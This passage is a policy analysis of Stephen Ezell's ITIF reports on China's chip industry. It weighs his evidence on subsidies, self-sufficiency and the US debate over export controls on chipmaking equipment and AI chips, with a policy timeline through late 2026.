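Chinese toolmakers have probably sold more since then, but they have not replaced foreign suppliers. China imported a record amount of chipmaking equipment in 2025 and made up about 37 percent of the world market, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator (2026), a Washington think tank. Silverado thought domestic production had probably risen too. YMTC is building a third factory in Wuhan, which Tom's Hardware took as a sign of confidence that Chinese tools will be able to support high-volume NAND production by 2027. NAND is a sensible place to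 try them because it relies heavily on etching and deposition. The position is less comfortable in DRAM, where Hess notes that CXMT is still expanding under restrictions on critical equipment.

The late start was partly due to policy. China had launched a state lithography project in 2008, but its main chip investment fund put most of its early money into manufacturing and design. Ezell quotes the analyst Paul Triolo, who says that officials concluded they had paid too little attention to equipment.

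### Design software and packaging

Chinese suppliers of electronic design automation (EDA) software had 11.5 percent of their home market in 2020, up from 6.2 percent in 2018. Analysts expected growth to slow, with the share reaching only 14 percent by 2025. Huawei announced in March 2023 that it had developed tools for designing chips at 14 nm and larger. Empyrean, the leading Chinese EDA firm, claimed to support some 7 nm and 5 nm work, but its prospectus told investors that its software could not yet handle the whole process of designing a digital chip. Ezell reasonably gives more weight to the prospectus, since a company has little reason to report weaknesses it doesn't have to investors.

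China has also tried to reduce its dependence on foreign processor designs through RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor follows. Anyone can use it without a licence from Arm or Intel. By early 2024, more than 100 sizeable Chinese companies were designing RISC-V chips, many for fairly ordinary consumer products.

Chinese firms had 38 percent of the packaging and testing market by August 2023. Ezell wrongly adds that the five largest contractors were all Chinese. The two largest were ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States, and he appears to have listed the five largest in China.

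China's large share of ordinary packaging is weak evidence of its ability in advanced packaging, in which a plant mounts logic dies and HBM side by side on a base with very dense wiring. Nvidia's AI chips depend on advanced packaging, and a shortage of TSMC's version held back their production. At ITIF's roundtable, Jimmy Goodrich said that China "really doesn't have that capability on the leading edge". Triolo was more positive, noting that some Chinese firms already combined several dies in one package. Huawei's Ascend chips, which combine two logic dies with HBM, support Triolo's view at least on volume, since the main limits on their production were memory and SMIC's capacity, not packaging. Shipment figures don't show how Chinese packaging compares with TSMC's in quality.

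### Mature-node chips and the subsidy argument

With mature-node chips, Ezell worries about China's prices more than its technology. These chips make up about three-quarters of the world's foundry capacity, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Foundational Fabs* (2023), a report on which he relies heavily. They include microcontrollers, the small processors that run appliances and parts of cars. His argument has four steps:

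1. State funds invest in chip firms without demanding the return that a private investor would want.
2. The firms build more capacity than they could otherwise finance, and sell at prices that ordinary investors would not accept.
3. Prices fall across the market, and unsubsidized rivals lose sales or profit.
4. The rivals pay for research on the next generation of chips out of profits on the current one, so they cut their research.

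A hypothetical example shows why the last step could be severe. Suppose a rival sells chips for $100, spends $70 making them and $15 on research, and keeps $15 as profit. If it has to match a 20 percent price cut, it has $10 left for research and profit, so even with no profit it would have to cut research by a third.

The evidence is strongest for the first step. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, studied 21 chip companies between 2014 and 2018. State subsidies were worth slightly over 40 percent of SMIC's revenue, 30 percent of Tsinghua Unigroup's and 22 percent of Hua Hong's, compared with at most 3 percent for TSMC, Intel and Samsung. Ezell takes these percentages from other people's summaries of the study, but they are consistent with the passage he quotes directly, which puts total support for SMIC and Tsinghua Unigroup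 above 30 percent of revenue. The OECD also found that new Chinese fabs tended to follow injections of state money.

The total is much less certain. China's national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014 and 200 billion in 2019. Ezell mentions plans for a third round of 300 billion, although the government had already set it up in May 2024 with 344 billion. Local governments have spent a good deal more. Ezell cites a US Commerce Department estimate of $150 billion over ten years, and the historian Chris Miller's suggestion that China had spent the equivalent of the CHIPS Act almost every year since 2014. The act provided $52.7 billion, so Miller's suggestion implies a total of roughly $500 billion. Ezell doesn't mention that this is more than three times the Commerce Department's estimate.

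The main evidence for the second and third steps is that the Chinese firm GigaDevice sold microcontrollers for 20 to more than 30 percent less than competitors such as STMicroelectronics in 2022 and 2023. The gap is large, but its size does not show that subsidies caused it. GigaDevice designs chips but owns no foundry, so any help from the subsidies in the OECD study would have reached it indirectly, through cheaper manufacturing. The passage Ezell quotes from *Foundational Fabs* attributes China's lower costs to subsidies "and other factors".

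Ezell supported the fourth step in an earlier report, ITIF's *Moore's Law Under Attack*, with a correlation of 0.93 between chip firms' revenue and their research spending the following year. This is less persuasive than it looks, because large firms have both more revenue and bigger research budgets than small ones. The correlation could therefore be high even if firms that lost sales kept up their research. Ezell also says the damage would reach chipmakers "at all node sizes", but it is unclear that it would spread that far. Nvidia and TSMC do not fund their next products from sales of cheap microcontrollers. The most exposed firms are those that depend on older chips for their income.

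The argument also depends on new capacity exceeding demand. Ezell says subsidies have already hurt the world's memory makers in this way, and during a glut they may well have. In 2026, however, buyers wanted more memory than all the manufacturers together could make, so the subsidized factories did not drive down prices. CXMT, which state investors created, had a gross margin of 89.5 percent in the third quarter, and Wang (2026), in *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage*, describes it as gaining pricing power. Its rivals' revenues also rose steeply. But the subsidized factories will remain when the shortage ends, and CXMT will have far more money to expand.

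Ezell cites a forecast that China's share of world mature-node chip production would grow from 31 percent in 2023 to 39 percent in 2027, which implies about 35 percent in 2025 if the rise was steady. China's equipment purchases are consistent with that. It made 37 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment purchases in 2025. That figure includes tools for memory and advanced logic, but China could not buy EUV machines, so its share of spending on mature-node equipment was probably higher. Silverado Policy Accelerator concluded from the import data that China's mature-node capacity was still growing. Silverado's chief executive told a congressional commission that China was using low prices to exploit its position in these chips (Stewart 2025, in *Dominance by Design*).

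Chinese customers buy Chinese chips because of government pressure as well as price. The government has told carmakers to avoid foreign chips where they can, and has ordered the largest telecom companies to remove foreign processors from their networks by 2027. Chinese chipmakers that win sales this way take revenue from foreign rivals without having to charge less.

### Self-sufficiency

In 2015 the government's Made in China 2025 plan set a target of 40 percent self-sufficiency in chips by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. Ezell expected the actual figure to be about 30 percent at the end of 2025. He doesn't define self-sufficiency, and the figure depends heavily on whether it counts all chips made in China or only those made by Chinese companies. In 2023, China had 31 percent of world NAND capacity if foreign companies' plants there, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, are included, but Chinese companies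 alone had about 5 percent.

Ezell's figures for 2023 set an upper limit on the second measure. American companies had half of world chip sales and made 36 percent of their sales in China, which comes to about 18 percent of the world total. All Chinese companies together had 7.2 percent. If Chinese firms had sold all their chips at home, and American firms had been the only foreign sellers there, Chinese firms would have supplied 28 percent of their own market (7.2 out of 25.3). The true figure was lower because South Korean, Taiwanese, Japanese and European companies also sell chips in China.

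Chinese firms would have had to more than double even that generous share in two years to reach 70 percent by 2025. They almost certainly did not, and 30 percent looks optimistic on this measure too. Goodrich thought true self-sufficiency would take at least another $1 trillion of investment.

China's self-sufficiency figures for 2026 will look better, partly because chip prices rose. CXMT's revenue in the third quarter alone was nearly half of what all Chinese chip companies together earned in 2023, and most of its growth came from higher prices. A measure based on sales could therefore show China becoming much more self-sufficient in a year when its factories made only a few more chips. These measures also leave out the imported machines inside the factories. They count a chip that CXMT makes on foreign equipment as fully Chinese, even though CXMT still needs foreign suppliers to expand.

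## The advice to the United States and the dispute over export controls

China's chip industry depends on imported machines, so the United States and its allies can slow it by restricting their export. Most of Ezell's recommendations concern taxes, training and trade, but the most disputed question in his policy advice is how strict these restrictions should be.

### Building up American chipmaking

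The CHIPS Act gave companies a tax credit worth 25 percent of what they invest in chip factories if construction starts before 1 January 2027. In the 2024 ITIF report, Ezell calls the credit one of the act's most powerful parts because companies can count on it, whereas a grant application may fail. He asks Congress to extend it to the end of the decade and open it to firms that design chips. In July 2025 Congress raised the rate to 35 percent in a wider tax law but did not move the deadline or add design firms, so the increase lowers costs only for factories that start construction before 2027.

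Ezell also wants the United States to train more engineers. He cites an industry forecast that the country will lack 67,000 skilled chip workers by 2030, and a 2017 study in which 81 percent of full-time graduate students in electrical engineering were from abroad. He proposes at least doubling the number of high schools that specialize in science and technology, and rewarding universities that do better at producing graduates in those fields. The new schools would come too late to ease the shortage by 2030, since a student who entered one in 2025 would finish a first degree around 2033. Keeping more of the foreign graduates would add engineers sooner, but Ezell treats reliance on them as a security weakness.

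On trade, Ezell wants the World Trade Organization (WTO) to count support from state-influenced companies as subsidy and to presume that an unreported subsidy does harm unless the subsidizing country proves otherwise. Rich countries could then consider import limits on heavily subsidized Chinese chips. But WTO members make rules by consensus, so China could block all of this. *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2* (Atkinson, Balbontin and colleagues, 2026), which Ezell co-wrote, is harsher about the WTO. It calls the organization a "paper tiger", though it still recommends bringing a subsidy case there.

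The United States could carry out two other proposals without China's agreement. Where China shuts American firms out of a sector, Ezell wants Washington to be able to shut Chinese firms out of the same sector in the United States. He also wants Washington to keep using the Entity List against companies that steal technology. His example is Fujian Jinhua, a memory-chip maker that the Justice Department charged in 2018 with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Micron. A federal judge acquitted the company in February 2024, six months before the report came out, but Ezell doesn't mention the verdict.

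### The argument from lost sales

Ezell has been wary of export controls for years because of their cost to American firms. In 2019 he told Bloomberg that they "are not an unalloyed good" (reproduced in ITIF 2019). Designing a chip or building a fab costs about the same however many chips the company sells, as ITIF's *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023) also points out. A lost sale therefore reduces income much more than costs, which leaves less money for research. Ezell draws the same link between sales and research in his case against Chinese subsidies. He says American chip firms make 36 percent of their sales in China, so broad controls could weaken the industry they are meant to protect.

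Ezell concludes that the United States should control a few products strictly and leave the rest uncontrolled. He names chipmaking equipment as a true "chokepoint", meaning something China needs and cannot easily get elsewhere. He opposes the United States acting alone and proposes that it agree on a common list of controlled products and shared licensing rules with Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Britain.

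ITIF later put numbers on the argument, though Ezell did not write the study. In ITIF's *Decoupling Risks*, published in November 2025, Trelysa Long modelled what would happen if American chip firms lost all their sales in China at once:

1. Chinese buyers accounted for $151.3 billion of the world chip market in 2024, and American firms supplied 50.7 percent of that, or about $77 billion. The model removes all of it.
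2. It hands those sales to other countries' firms in proportion to their existing market shares. South Korean firms gain about $21 billion and Chinese firms only $9 billion.
3. It assumes that American firms go on spending 17.7 percent of their sales on research. Their research budget falls by about $14 billion, from $56 billion to $43 billion.

The $77 billion is 24 percent of American firms' worldwide sales, well below Ezell's 36 percent. His figure comes from a 2023 Citi publication, and the two sources probably define a sale in China differently. At 36 percent of the same total, sales in China would be about $114 billion.

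Research spending also falls by 24 percent, but this follows from the assumption that it stays a fixed share of sales. Long considers that assumption conservative, since she expects the share to drop when sales do. A firm that feared for its future might instead protect its research and cut something else.

Long's breakdown by product is less reliable than the total. She spreads the lost sales across products according to world demand, which gives a loss of $20.1 billion in memory. Micron, the only large American memory maker, had total sales of about $25 billion in its 2024 financial year, and China had already banned its products from critical infrastructure. South Korea's large estimated gain comes mostly from this memory figure, so that estimate is probably too high.

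Full decoupling was also far from actual policy, as Long acknowledges. In her mildest scenario, the United States only puts certain Chinese companies on the Entity List, and American firms lose 10 percent of their Chinese sales, or $7.7 billion. That would reduce their research by about 2.4 percent.

The best evidence in Ezell's report on the effects of actual export controls is a 2024 paper by Matteo Crosignani and co-authors, which examined American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under such controls. The suppliers dropped Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover, and did not replace them with new customers in other countries. Macchiavelli, one of the co-authors, adds in *Back & Forth 5*, a debate published by CSIS, that the suppliers' revenue, profits and stock market value fell.

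These results support the first half of Ezell's argument, that controls cost American firms money they can't easily replace. They support the second half less strongly, since neither Ezell's quotation nor Macchiavelli's summary includes any effect on research. The suppliers' failure to find new customers also may not hold in a shortage, such as the one in memory chips in 2026, when a maker can sell elsewhere what it withholds from China. The controls had not visibly reduced American firms' share of world chip sales by 2024, when it was 50.4 percent, against 50.2 percent a year earlier, though the AI boom may have hidden some of the damage.

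### The case for stricter controls

Advocates of stricter controls base their case on computing power. In *AI and the American Dream*, a statement to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) argues that computing power will probably decide the contest in AI and is what China lacks most. Feith, a former State Department and National Security Council official, points out that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said a shortage of advanced chips holds them back. He cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei would produce only 1 or 2 percent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei with Nvidia alone gives a higher figure, at under 4 percent.

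On this view, American market share in China is the wrong measure of success, because every advanced chip sold there helps a Chinese company train better models and build cloud services that compete with American ones in other countries. Girishankar and Borman, who reply to Macchiavelli in the CSIS debate, accept that controls reduce American firms' sales, but argue that those firms would lose more if China reached the frontier sooner and then took their customers worldwide. This is the strongest answer to Ezell, because his own report describes Chinese companies doing that in solar panels and telecom equipment.

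Both camps want to restrict equipment, but they differ on how widely. "Finished AI chips give China compute today", Feith writes, while machines will let it make its own later. *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire's (2025) testimony to a House subcommittee, calls equipment controls the United States' most decisive leverage. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks controls on named companies can't keep up with China's construction of new fabs and its complex corporate ownership. He wants to keep all equipment capable of advanced production out of the whole country. At the same hearing, Ball (2025) blamed large gaps in existing controls for much of China's recent progress.

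Ezell's evidence supports the case for export controls. He writes that they "have certainly slowed Biren", and he reports that YMTC cut back after it went on the Entity List. This doesn't contradict his call for restraint, since controls can slow Chinese companies and still cost American ones too much in lost sales. But he never compares the two effects, because he gives a figure for the American sales at risk but doesn't estimate how long the controls delay China. YMTC's later recovery suggests that the delay can be short when a company can still get most of its machines.

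Ezell's exception for equipment is also hard to reconcile with his argument about sales. China buys more than a third of the world's chipmaking equipment, so toolmakers could lose a lot of sales too. The 36 percent figure covers only chip firms, so Ezell offers no estimate of what the controls he favours would cost.

Ezell and McGuire both address the problem that allies' export controls are weaker than American ones. According to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, Japan requires licences for 23 types of technology but has no equivalent of the Entity List, and Dutch controls cover only a few products. Neither country names China as a concern. Ezell would negotiate with allies and help them modernize their rules. McGuire would pressure them. The United States claims authority over some foreign-made equipment but exempts key allies, and he would suspend the exemptions until their controls match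 American ones.

Past experience with multilateral export controls is discouraging. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) examines CoCom, the committee through which Western countries restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. Its list of controlled goods grew over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. Atkinson and colleagues describe a similar problem with China as a prisoner's dilemma. Allies would do best if they all restricted sales, but each one gains by selling while the others refrain. A survey reported in *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) gives some idea of the temptation. Among members of the US-China Business Council with export licences stuck in review, 82 percent said that a Chinese or other foreign supplier was ready to take the order. These companies want faster licences, so they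 have reason to stress the competition.

Ezell's position was tougher in 2026 than in 2024, but he still opposed some trade restrictions. The March report he co-wrote makes more than 100 recommendations, many of them aimed at slowing Chinese firms, and rejects the idea that the United States need only improve its own performance. It opposes "sales decoupling", however, because the money American companies earn in China doesn't go to their Chinese rivals. In an ITIF statement that January, Ezell also opposed broad tariffs on chips, but he accepted a 25 percent tariff on some AI chips bound for China, which he considered narrow enough to avoid serious harm.

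### Did controls speed up China's drive?

Ezell calls it a "canard" that export controls provoked China into building its own chip industry, but he accepts that they added urgency. The dates support his first point, since China adopted its national chip plan in 2014, eight years before the broad controls of October 2022.

The second point is harder to test. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, in CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (March 2026), find that controls have "clearly accelerated" a long-standing localization effort. This is plausible because a Chinese fab has little reason to try an unproven Chinese machine until a ban stops it from buying the best foreign one. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (September 2026), Wessner concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure a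 lasting American lead, and recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment at home, which is close to Ezell's advice.

Feith replies that China came to dominate high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries and drones without facing comparable controls, so it would have pursued chips anyway. He says easing the controls would only subsidize that effort. Girishankar and Borman had already made a related objection to some of their CSIS colleagues, arguing that the controls should be judged by how fast China would have advanced without them. They think it would have advanced faster.

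These positions conflict less than they seem to, because controls can make China try harder and still leave it further behind than it would otherwise be. Extra money doesn't immediately replace a machine China can't buy. The third round of China's national chip fund, in 2024, was 72 percent larger than the second, which fits Ezell's claim about urgency. But the second round was already 44 percent larger than the first, so the fund's growth began before 2022. Macchiavelli, who worries that controls spur China's efforts, concedes that there is almost no empirical evidence of how large this effect is.

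In December 2025 Washington relaxed its rules and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more capable chip than any China could make at scale. According to Castro (2026), in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it the following month. Feith reports that none had arrived by April. Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency evidently no longer depends on American controls. That supports Ezell's "canard" point but weakens his argument from lost sales, because lifting a control will not bring back customers whose government tells them to buy Chinese.

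### Policy since August 2024

American policy on AI chips loosened in 2025 and tightened again in late 2026:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The United States blocks sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China |
| May 2025 | It stops enforcing a Biden-era rule on AI chip exports worldwide, leaving gaps for Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries |
| July 2025 | It allows H20 sales again |
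| November 2025 | China reportedly tells state-funded data centres to use Chinese AI chips |
| December 2025 | The United States agrees to H200 sales |
| January 2026 | China discourages purchases of the H200 |
| May 2026 | The US Commerce Department says that Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries need licences for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips |
| November 2026 | It restricts remote access to AI chips and tightens exports to five countries |

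The H200 permission came with limits on volume, testing in the United States and a 25 percent tariff, according to the trade publication PYMNTS.

Chinese companies had other ways to get American computing power. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the power draw of the restricted Nvidia chips that reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. Companies could also rent chips in foreign data centres without bringing them into China.

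The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November aimed to close that route (Haslam, 2026, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*). According to McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, the rule has three main parts. It stops Chinese companies from renting large quantities of chips they are barred from buying. It requires licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It also restores restrictions meant to stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung. Huawei obtained the TSMC wafers for its Ascend chips through such companies.

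In early December, McGuire expected Congress to pass three further measures by the end of the year. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Another, the MATCH Act, would ban exports to China of all ASML's immersion DUV machines, the type SMIC uses to make its most advanced chips.

Castro, Ezell's colleague at ITIF, argued against sweeping new limits in November. He wrote during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspected of helping Chinese customers get around the chip rules. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Castro accepts that remote access is a problem, but fears that a badly written law would burden legitimate cloud services. He also objects that the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales that meet every existing requirement, leaving companies unsure what they may sell. He prefers targeted enforcement,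 which is broadly consistent with Ezell's 2024 advice.

### What stricter enforcement could achieve

*Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December, estimates how much these choices matter. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. If Washington stopped smuggling and remote access and withdrew the H200 licences, the American total in 2027 would be 12 times the Chinese one instead of 6 times. If it instead struck deals with Beijing and let Chinese firms rent computing power through large American cloud companies, the advantage would peak at 7 times in 2027 and then shrink.

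By 2030 the result depends heavily on how many AI chips China can make for itself:

| American advantage in 2030 | China expands production successfully | China struggles to expand |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 3 times | 5 times |
| Strict enforcement | 5 times | 17 times |

Strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead whether China succeeds or struggles to produce chips, but it achieves far more if China struggles. If China succeeds, the lead is no larger than it would be under the lenient policy if China struggled. Chipmaking equipment therefore matters more than the argument over H200 sales suggests, because it helps determine whether China succeeds. Rhodium's estimates support the priority that Ezell and McGuire both give to equipment. They give less support to Ezell's caution about AI chips, although they measure computing power and not the cost to American companies.

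Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a policy between the two, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will keep the US government from committing to either.
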